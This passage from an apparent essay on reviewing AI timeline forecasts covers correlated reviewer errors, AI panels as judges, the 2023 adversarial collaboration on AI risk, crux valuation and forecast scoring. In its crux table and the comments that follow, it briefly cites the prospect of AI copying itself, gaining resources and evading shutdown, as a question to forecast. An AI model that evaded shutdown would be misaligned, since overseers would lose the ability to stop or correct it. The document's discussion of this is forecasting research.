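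Slow adoption becomes a serious counter-case when the commissioner cares about effects. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know when people will lose their jobs, and a forecast that puts mass unemployment within months of TED-AI depends on the rapid adoption that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute. Even at OpenAI, which builds the agents and is eager to use them, staff intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, in the six months before its September report.

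## How much a partly dependent challenge is worth

Few counter-cases are fully independent of the forecast they challenge. Tadepalli accepts METR's measurement of the acceleration at Anthropic, and Naam needs METR's scale to express the gap he found. Whoever commissioned the review has to decide how much such a challenge should count. That depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated if they give dates, or, if they raise objections, on whether one reviewer would have raised an objection without hearing it from another.

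### Counting reviewers whose errors are correlated

Suppose *n* equally accurate reviewers each estimate the date of a milestone. Each estimate misses the true date by an error with variance σ². The errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the summed errors contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of reviewers. Averaging divides the total by *n*²:

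variance of the average = (*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²) / *n*² = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The average of *m* independent reviewers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers, which is how many fully independent reviewers would be as informative as the actual group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
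| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Any number | No limit | Under 5 | Under 2 | Under 1.25 |

Ten reviewers at a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 2, because *m*, the equivalent number of independent reviewers, approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low.

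Two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are also worth 1.8 independent reviewers, so a commissioner could replace the ten with two people who use different sources. Adding an eleventh reviewer like the other ten would raise the effective number by only 0.015. A reviewer whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1, but only if the commissioner gave that person about a third of the total weight. With a plain average of all eleven, the effective number would be only 2.2.

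A timeline review often compares one forecast with one rival. With *n* = 2, the rival adds 2/(1 + ρ) − 1 = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) of an independent opinion, where ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts that resolve only once, but a reviewer can estimate it from a dependency table, as the share of each forecast's error variance that comes from inputs both use.

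Suppose a forecaster and a critic both rely on METR's tasks, which typically throw the date off by three years, and on the same projection of computing power, which typically throws it off by two. Each also makes separate errors of about three years. The variances are 9, 4 and 9, so ρ is 13/22, or 0.59, and the challenge is worth about a quarter of an independent opinion. If the critic replaces METR's tasks with a measure that is just as unreliable but goes wrong for different reasons, ρ falls to 4/22 and the challenge is worth about 0.7. The critic's forecast is then worth more than twice as much to someone who already has the original, even though it is no more accurate.

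With one forecaster and one equally accurate critic, the correlation affects the width of the combined forecast but not its centre. If they say 2031 and 2041, the best combined date is 2036 at any correlation below 1. The correlation can affect the centre when one side has more people. Nine critics who all took 2041 from the same report should count as one critic, which still gives 2036, while a plain average of the ten dates would give 2040.

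### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose every reviewer's date is also wrong by the same amount *b*, perhaps because they all use a measure that makes AI look better at real work than it is. The expected squared error of their average is then

*b*² + (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The *b*² term doesn't depend on *n*, so adding reviewers doesn't reduce it. If the shared bias is 3 years and each reviewer's separate errors have a standard deviation of 4 years, the typical error is 5 years for one reviewer, 3.3 for the average of ten, and 3.0 for the average of a thousand.

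Comparing the reviewers' dates won't reveal the bias either, because it moves them all together. Correlated errors also move the dates together, so the spread of the dates understates them. If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of four years and the correlation is 0.5, ten reviewers' dates will have a spread of only about 2.8 years. Treating the dates as independent would give their average a standard error of 0.9 years, when it is really 3.0. For this reason, the pooled estimate in the 2022 review of Karnofsky's timelines was too narrow.

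### Two objections, or one objection twice

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030, which is odds of 3 to 2. A reviewer raises an objection that is three times as likely to come up if the milestone won't arrive by then as if it will. The forecaster should divide the odds by 3, which gives 1 to 2, or 33%. A colleague of the reviewer then raises an equally strong objection. If the two objections are independent, the forecaster should divide by 3 again, which gives 1 to 6, or 14%. If the colleague is only repeating the reviewer, the forecast should stay at 33%.

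For cases in between, the colleague's objection divides the odds by

P(colleague objects | reviewer objected, forecast wrong) / P(colleague objects | reviewer objected, forecast right).

This ratio is 3 for an independent objection and 1 for a pure repetition. It falls quickly as the chance of repetition rises. Suppose each person, working alone, would object 60% of the time if the forecast were wrong and 20% of the time if it were right, and that the colleague sometimes just adopts the reviewer's verdict:

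| Chance that the colleague adopts the reviewer's verdict | Both objections together divide the odds by | Forecast falls from 60% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 14% |
| 25% | 5.3 | 22% |
| 50% | 4 | 27% |
| 75% | 3.4 | 31% |
| 100% | 3 | 33% |

A 25% chance of copying undoes more than 40% of the extra fall. If the forecast is right, two people working separately will both object by mistake only 4% of the time, but even occasional copying makes this much more common.

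Forecasters can also give separate evidence too little credit. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) gives the example of two analysts who each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One discovers secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Their combined estimate should be above 40%, because each analyst would presumably have gone higher on learning what the other knew. If the two discoveries are independent signs of an attack, the odds formula gives 84%. A red team with its own evidence should therefore report how far that evidence moved its estimate, as well as its final probability.

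### Programmers who made the same mistakes

People who work separately can still make the same errors. This matters to safety engineers because some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority result when their outputs differ. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random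 cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. Their individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

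Knight and Leveson suggest that mistakes that only one programmer makes may be the easiest for a compiler or a test to catch, which would leave the misunderstandings that many people share. If forecasting works the same way, careful reviewers will make fewer errors than careless ones, but they will have a larger proportion of their errors in common.

This was one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The original paper concluded that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but it did not reject the method and said that more versions might make up the difference.

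### The estimates at Abbottabad

Reviewers who rely on the same evidence can also disagree widely. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the leader of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and most people were near 80%. A red team told to question the evidence gave the lowest estimate, 30% or 40%. President Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty.

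Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that the estimates varied so widely because of people's past experience. He had been through the mistaken estimates of Iraqi weapons. Part of the case rested on a phone call in which a man believed to be bin Laden's former courier said he was with the same people as before. If the analysts had misunderstood that call, every estimate, from the team leader's to the red team's, would have been too high.

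Friedman and Zeckhauser average estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% to get 69%, well above Obama's figure. They would give the red team less weight because its instructions slanted its answer. Leaving out its estimate gives 78%. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show whose probability was best.

It is right to discount an estimate from people who were ordered to be sceptical, but the estimate is still useful as a limit. Analysts who were trying to doubt the evidence still put the chance at no less than 30% or 40%. A timeline red team's most extreme date can also serve as a limit, if its members also give the dates they believe.

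### AI systems as reviewers

*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. The same models could supply a red team with dozens of reviewers overnight, so it matters how similar the reviewers' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

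Researchers have since applied the effective-number formula to panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who credits the formula to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus. Spiro reports only the correlation, so the last figure in the table comes from putting it into the formula:

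| Source | Task | AI reviewers | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Which of two answers is better? | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | Are these product labels right? | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | How likely is this event? | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

On the sentence task, the nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Panels of ten people had a higher effective number, roughly 4 to 6, though Kohli had to treat the annotators as interchangeable to estimate it. A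 panel can still be worthwhile, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel beat each of its members.

The forecasting result is the most relevant to timelines and also the easiest to misread. Spiro defines an error as the probability a model gave minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Every model's error contains the same outcome, so the errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing else in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of exactly 1. The 0.77 correlation therefore overstates how much the models' reasoning overlaps. A firmer finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. "Will AI reach this milestone by 2030?" is also a yes/no question, so a panel with that bias would favour early dates however many models it contained. The models tested were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and newer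 ones may not share this bias.

A red team also needs reviewers who can recognise good research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers, and most models were near chance. The study did not directly measure shared errors, but they would make low accuracy harder to overcome by adding models. A verdict that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, compared with 3.3 for one that is right 77% of the time. Three independent models would therefore be about as informative as one researcher. At the correlation Kohli found on the sentence task, no number of models would be as informative as three independent ones. A more accurate model would deserve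 more weight, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, its remaining errors would closely resemble those of other strong models.

These limits apply when a red team asks AI systems for opinions, but not when it asks them to find errors that a person can check. If a model reports a bug in the forecaster's code, the forecaster can fix the code and see how far the date moves, no matter how many other models missed the bug. AI reviewers are therefore much more useful for finding such errors than for voting on a date.

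### When dependent agreement still counts

Philosophers disagree about how much an opinion is worth when the person holding it took it from someone else. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Anyone who already knows the guru's view learns nothing from the followers' agreement, because the followers would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. In the formula for the colleague's objection, each follower contributes a ratio of 1. Goldman thinks a follower's agreement counts, even without complete independence, if the follower is at least somewhat more likely to accept the guru's claim when it is true than when it is false.

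Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, replies that people who rely on others are rarely so passive. Someone can take a belief from an expert and still judge whether the expert is reliable, watch for evidence against the belief, and give it up if they find any. That person's agreement is worth something even though the belief came from the expert.

Suppose a colleague checks the reviewer's objection against the data, and would endorse it 90% of the time if the forecast were wrong and 45% if the forecast were right. The endorsement depends entirely on the reviewer's work, but it still halves the odds that the forecast is right. The forecaster who had fallen from 60% to 33% should now go to 20%. Goldman could accept this calculation, so the practical dispute is about how often people check objections against the data.

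The value of a partly dependent challenge also depends on what it could have found. Someone who reanalysed METR's raw data before March 2026 could have caught the statistical mistake that METR later corrected, but could not have learned whether METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company. Their agreement should therefore count as evidence about the statistics but not about the tasks. The people who in 2018 repeated a prediction they had heard from someone they trusted had checked neither the prediction nor its source, much like the followers in Goldman's guru example.

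### Disagreeing over the same data on purpose

One advantage of shared evidence is that it can't be the reason a forecaster and a critic disagree. Suppose the forecaster's error is *c* + *u*₁ and the critic's is *c* + *u*₂, where *c* comes from the data they share and *u*₁ and *u*₂ come from everything else. The average of their dates is wrong by *c* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2, which includes the shared error in full, but the difference between their dates is *u*₁ − *u*₂, which doesn't include it at all.

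A critic who reuses part of a forecast can find out which assumption causes the disagreement. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2029, and a critic who uses different data and a different growth curve predicts 2035. The two dates alone don't show which change matters. If the critic reruns the forecaster's data with the new curve and gets 2034, the curve accounts for five of the six years. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart on the same model, so a reviewer could have swapped their settings one at a time to find which contributed most to the gap.

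Some causes of disagreement are easier to remove than others. Baig and colleagues recruited researchers to read the same proposals, and at first their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Transcripts of their discussions showed that in 17% of the disagreements one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Rereading can fix the first problem, and a reference can fix the second. In another 23%, the two had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. New evidence could settle a difference in expectations, but the proposal itself could not.

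## Exchanging arguments and revising the forecast

A counter-case may contain a dozen objections, and a forecaster who answers them all in one reply can easily skip the hardest. Writing a separate reply to each objection prevents this, especially if the forecaster must also state how far each one moves the median.

### Replying to each objection

Before anyone replies, each side should restate the other's argument until the other side accepts the restatement. This removes simple misreadings, which caused about a sixth of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues examined. The forecaster can then fill in a table like this one, for an invented forecast:

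| Objection | Reply | Change to the median |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time comes from too few AI systems | Accepted, and replaced with a longer series | 5 months later |
| The milestone may need a much longer time horizon | Partly accepted, with a wider range | 8 months later, and the 90% date 6 years later |
| Companies will run short of chips | Rejected, because the model already includes a shortage | None |
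| Benchmark gains won't carry over to real research | Unresolved, and added to the list of cruxes | None until May 2027 |

Changes can interact, so the forecaster should also rerun the model with all of them and give the total.

The exchange should end with either a dated revision, with the old version kept online, or a stated reason for leaving the forecast unchanged. "I had already allowed for this" is a good reason if the forecaster can show where the forecast did so. Without a dated revision, readers may never learn what effect a critique had, as happened with the one by titotal.

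The commissioner should name one person, from neither side, to decide when the exchange ends and which forecast the organisation will use. That person shouldn't decide what the forecaster believes. If the organisation plans around 2034 and the forecaster still thinks it will be 2031, the record should show both dates rather than a compromise, so that the forecaster's actual view can be scored later.

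Language models may be able to do some of the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether language models could organise the material, structure the debate and suggest experiments. The two sides still have to agree that a suggested test would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an unusually well-documented exchange of this kind in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Timelines came up only as one source of disagreement.

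The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to put the same chance above 10%. They found this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

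Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk. The medians barely moved:

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
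|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

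A timeline forecaster who expects next year's evidence to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. One sceptic made this kind of revision on a call. They asked how likely the next seven years were to change their own forecast, and suggested about 50%, with any change almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

### How the project valued a crux

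Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and one-hour forecasts on four. For each question, a participant gave the probability of catastrophe, P(*U*), the probability that the crux would happen, P(*c*), and the probability of catastrophe if it did, P(*U*|*c*). Those three numbers fix the probability of catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen:

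P(*U*|not *c*) = (P(*U*) − P(*c*) × P(*U*|*c*)) / (1 − P(*c*)).

The value of the crux is the distance the participant expects to move, averaged over the two outcomes:

value = P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + (1 − P(*c*)) × D(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)),

where D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than its size in percentage points would suggest.

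Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of the catastrophe at 20%, gives a crux a 35% chance, and would go to 28% if it happened. That person would fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the crux is worth 0.0045, about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The project's data, published as Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic who put the risk at 3%, gave a crux about AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance, and would have stayed at 3% either way, so that crux was worth nothing.

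These are the median answers to five of the questions:

| What happens by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
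| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

Each camp's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, with the sceptics following superforecasters and the concerned following alignment researchers. Both camps probably saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, but a red team learns from this kind of answer whom a forecaster trusts, not what evidence would persuade that forecaster.

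The mathematics question shows how a dramatic event can fail as a crux. The list included the then-unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI agents at OpenAI have since solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Yet by their own account, neither camp would have changed its forecast much.

#### Cruxes that bring people together

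The organisers also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The METR question did best. For the middle pair in that ranking, who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
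| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would widen the gap between the two forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the outcomes using a compromise between the two forecasters' probabilities, about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. On their logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

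Even this small narrowing depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. A coherent forecaster expects their updated forecast to equal their current one on average. So if two forecasters give a crux the same probability, their expected disagreement can't shrink, whatever they would conclude from the result. A red team looking for common ground should choose events that the two sides predict differently but would interpret the same way.

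A question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 met only half of that requirement. The concerned gave such growth a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. But ten participants thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower risk, and four no change. Some took it as proof of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people had learned to control AI.

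### What the camps expected, and when

The two camps nearly agreed on how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned, and three sceptics answered "never".

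The sceptics explained the long gap by saying that important jobs might remain among the last 5%, robots might lag behind software, useful training data might run out, and people might decide against deploying AI widely. As in the dispute about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, people can agree about an early milestone and disagree widely about a later one. The agreement about 2100 may also hide a large disagreement about timing, because someone with a median of 2035 and someone with a median of 2075 could both give 90% by 2100.

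The camps were closer on whether AI would ever do great harm than on when. The organisers asked about a group of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being:

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

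The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was a disagreement about speed.

### Two readings of small movement

Rosenberg and colleagues point to different long-run expectations and worldviews to explain why the two camps disagreed. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the forecasters didn't understand the arguments for AI risk, but Rosenberg and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because by the end each camp could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned camp started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed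 about which claim was extraordinary.

The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how likely they could consider a large upward revision. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise their forecast to 1% or higher.

The arguments may have been weak, or at least familiar, and people may have been right not to change their forecasts. The participants mostly exchanged opinions about the distant future, whereas adversarial collaborators in science usually design a study and get new data. Even then, clear changes of mind are uncommon. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scientists who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs, and classed about 34% of the answers as yes, 24% as no and 41% as "complicated".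 By a loose standard the 2023 project did better, since 15 of its 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, but most of those changes were very small.

The other reading is that the camps differ in assumptions that no evidence before 2030 will affect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a result by Robert Aumann that supports this reading. If rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and all know each other's current probabilities and know that the others are rational, they can't disagree. People who still disagree after eight weeks must therefore have started from different beliefs or doubt each other's reasoning, and these participants seem to have done both.

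The low value of the cruxes doesn't prove this reading, because the project may have missed better cruxes. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a related problem in consciousness research. When every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle on a test that is peripheral to the theories.

Three further tests could help to separate the readings:

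- **Neutral readers.** Give both cases to informed people who haven't taken a side. If they don't move either, the arguments are probably weak. If they move in different directions depending on how far they trust theoretical arguments, assumptions matter more.
- **Borrowed premises.** Ask each side for the forecast it would make if the other's main premise were true. If most of the gap disappears, that premise explains it.
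- **Resolved cruxes.** See whether people move as little as they said they would. The concerned mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to them, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially when policymakers began to pay attention.

A timeline forecaster has less excuse for leaving a forecast unchanged than these participants had. Nothing that happens by 2030 can settle what AI will do by 2100, but a forecaster who expects an SAR in 2027 and a critic who expects one in 2040 should expect different developments within a year or two.

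### Private review, then public critique

A forecaster can correct a mistake or change their mind more easily when the critique is private, but readers of the final version can't tell which objections the forecaster ignored. Public critique lets readers see those objections and reaches people the forecaster would never have asked, but it also makes every concession feel like a small public defeat.

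About 25 people commented on the 2023 project's report before publication. One of them, Alex Lawsen, pointed out that participants might imagine different events when they answered the same question. For example, when asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture something that only technically met the definition.

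Readers found more problems once the results were public. Within two days, Ryan Greenblatt commented under *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) that the question about AI displacing humans was hard to interpret. It was unclear whether it covered people who defer to AI advisers that serve them well, or people who gradually turn into AI themselves. Some of the 405-year gap between the camps' forecasts may come from different readings of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post questioned the best crux, arguing that an AI that needs specialised hardware could find evading shutdown much harder than meeting the crux's other conditions.

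These were good objections, but they came ten months after the participants had given their answers. A red team can avoid this by publishing its definitions and proposed cruxes for comment before anyone assigns probabilities to them. Both sides can keep their objections and replies private until they have finished, then publish them together.

### A crux with a threshold

Suppose a forecaster and a critic disagree about when an SAR will arrive but agree that OpenAI's data on its staff's tasks are relevant. By May 2027, the 80% time horizon on those tasks would be about 42 minutes if it doubled every five months, and about 21 minutes if it kept growing at its recent pace. They set the threshold at 30 minutes, about half a doubling from each figure.

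The forecaster now writes down how likely a horizon of at least 30 minutes would be for each possible arrival date. The probabilities here are invented, and for simplicity no SAR arrives before June 2027:

| SAR arrives | Forecast now | Chance of 30 minutes or more | Forecast after 30 or more | Forecast after less than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 to end of 2028 | 30% | 80% | 47% | 12% |
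| 2029–2030 | 20% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 40% | 20% | 31% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 20% | 10% | 41% |
| **Median** | **End of 2030** | | **Spring 2029** | **Mid-2034** |

Multiplying the first two columns row by row and adding the products gives a 51% chance of reaching the threshold. The first entry after a positive result is 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.51, or 47%. The forecaster has committed to moving the median about 21 months earlier if OpenAI's agents reach 30 minutes, and three and a half years later if they don't.

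The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the present one. For arrival by the end of 2028, 51% of 47% plus 49% of 12% is 30%, which matches the present forecast. The medians don't have to average out. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise answers that broke the rules of probability, and discarded six of the 647 sets of answers because they still broke those rules.

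By the project's formula, resolving this crux would be about 12% as valuable as learning whether an SAR will arrive by the end of 2028. In 2023, the median participant's best crux scored 5% in the concerned camp and 10% among the sceptics. Both figures are lower, so the forecaster should check whether the second column gives too much weight to one measurement.

The critic fills in the same table. Suppose they accept the second column but give the four periods 10%, 15%, 35% and 40%. A horizon of 30 minutes would move their median from mid-2034 to late 2031, and the gap between the two medians would shrink from about 3.6 years to 2.6. A critic who thinks staff tasks are no evidence of research ability would write the same percentage in every row of the second column and wouldn't move, which would show both sides that they should be arguing about that column.

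With a single threshold, a result of 31 minutes instead of 29 would move the forecaster's median by more than five years. Three bands work better, because a result in the middle one, say 25 to 35 minutes, would leave the median roughly where it is. The two sides should also agree beforehand what to do if OpenAI stops publishing the data or its staff start giving their agents harder tasks.

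## Scoring the forecast and its critics

A forecaster and a critic who have agreed on a threshold can find out within months which of them came closer. They can also score the critic's other objections if the commissioner keeps a log of them. Each entry needs an event in the next year that is more or less likely if the objection is right, a probability from each side, and a neutral person to judge whether the event happened.

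### Turning objections into predictions

This log comes from an invented review, with invented results filled in at the end of 2027:

| Objection | What it predicts for 2027 | Forecaster | Red team | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The growth trend comes from too few AI systems | The best 80% time horizon grows less than fourfold | 30% | 65% | No |
| Companies will run short of chips | The leading company's computing power grows by less than half | 15% | 40% | No |
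| Benchmark gains won't carry over to real research | An AI company's agents still fail most staff tasks that take a human a day | 40% | 75% | Yes |
| The milestone may need a much longer time horizon | Nothing | – | – | – |

The last objection may matter more than the others, but it does not change the forecast for 2027. It should stay in the log as untested, so that nobody mistakes a good score on the other three objections for an answer to it.

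The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On the objection about real research:

- Forecaster: (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36
- Red team: (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06

Over all three questions, the forecaster averages 0.158 and the red team 0.215. The forecaster wins overall but loses badly on real research, which is most relevant to when AI could replace researchers. A commissioner who looked only at the averages would miss that loss.

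Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. When a critic described the AI forecasts on Metaculus as near chance, Metaculus objected that a score of 0.207 is not like flipping a coin. Metaculus was right, but a well-calibrated forecaster who was about 71% sure every time would expect the same score, so the skill was modest. For dates and amounts, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If the two sides have answered different questions, the scorer also has to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* penalizes mistakes less on hard questions and gives less credit for successes on easy ones.

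A short log of forecasts is not enough to rank two reasonable forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, a critic gives 50%, and such events happen 70% of the time. The forecaster will get the better average score only about 65% of the time. The forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only with more than 80 questions.

### The forecasts that have resolved

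In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute scored the first 38 of its 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had expected too little of AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

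| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
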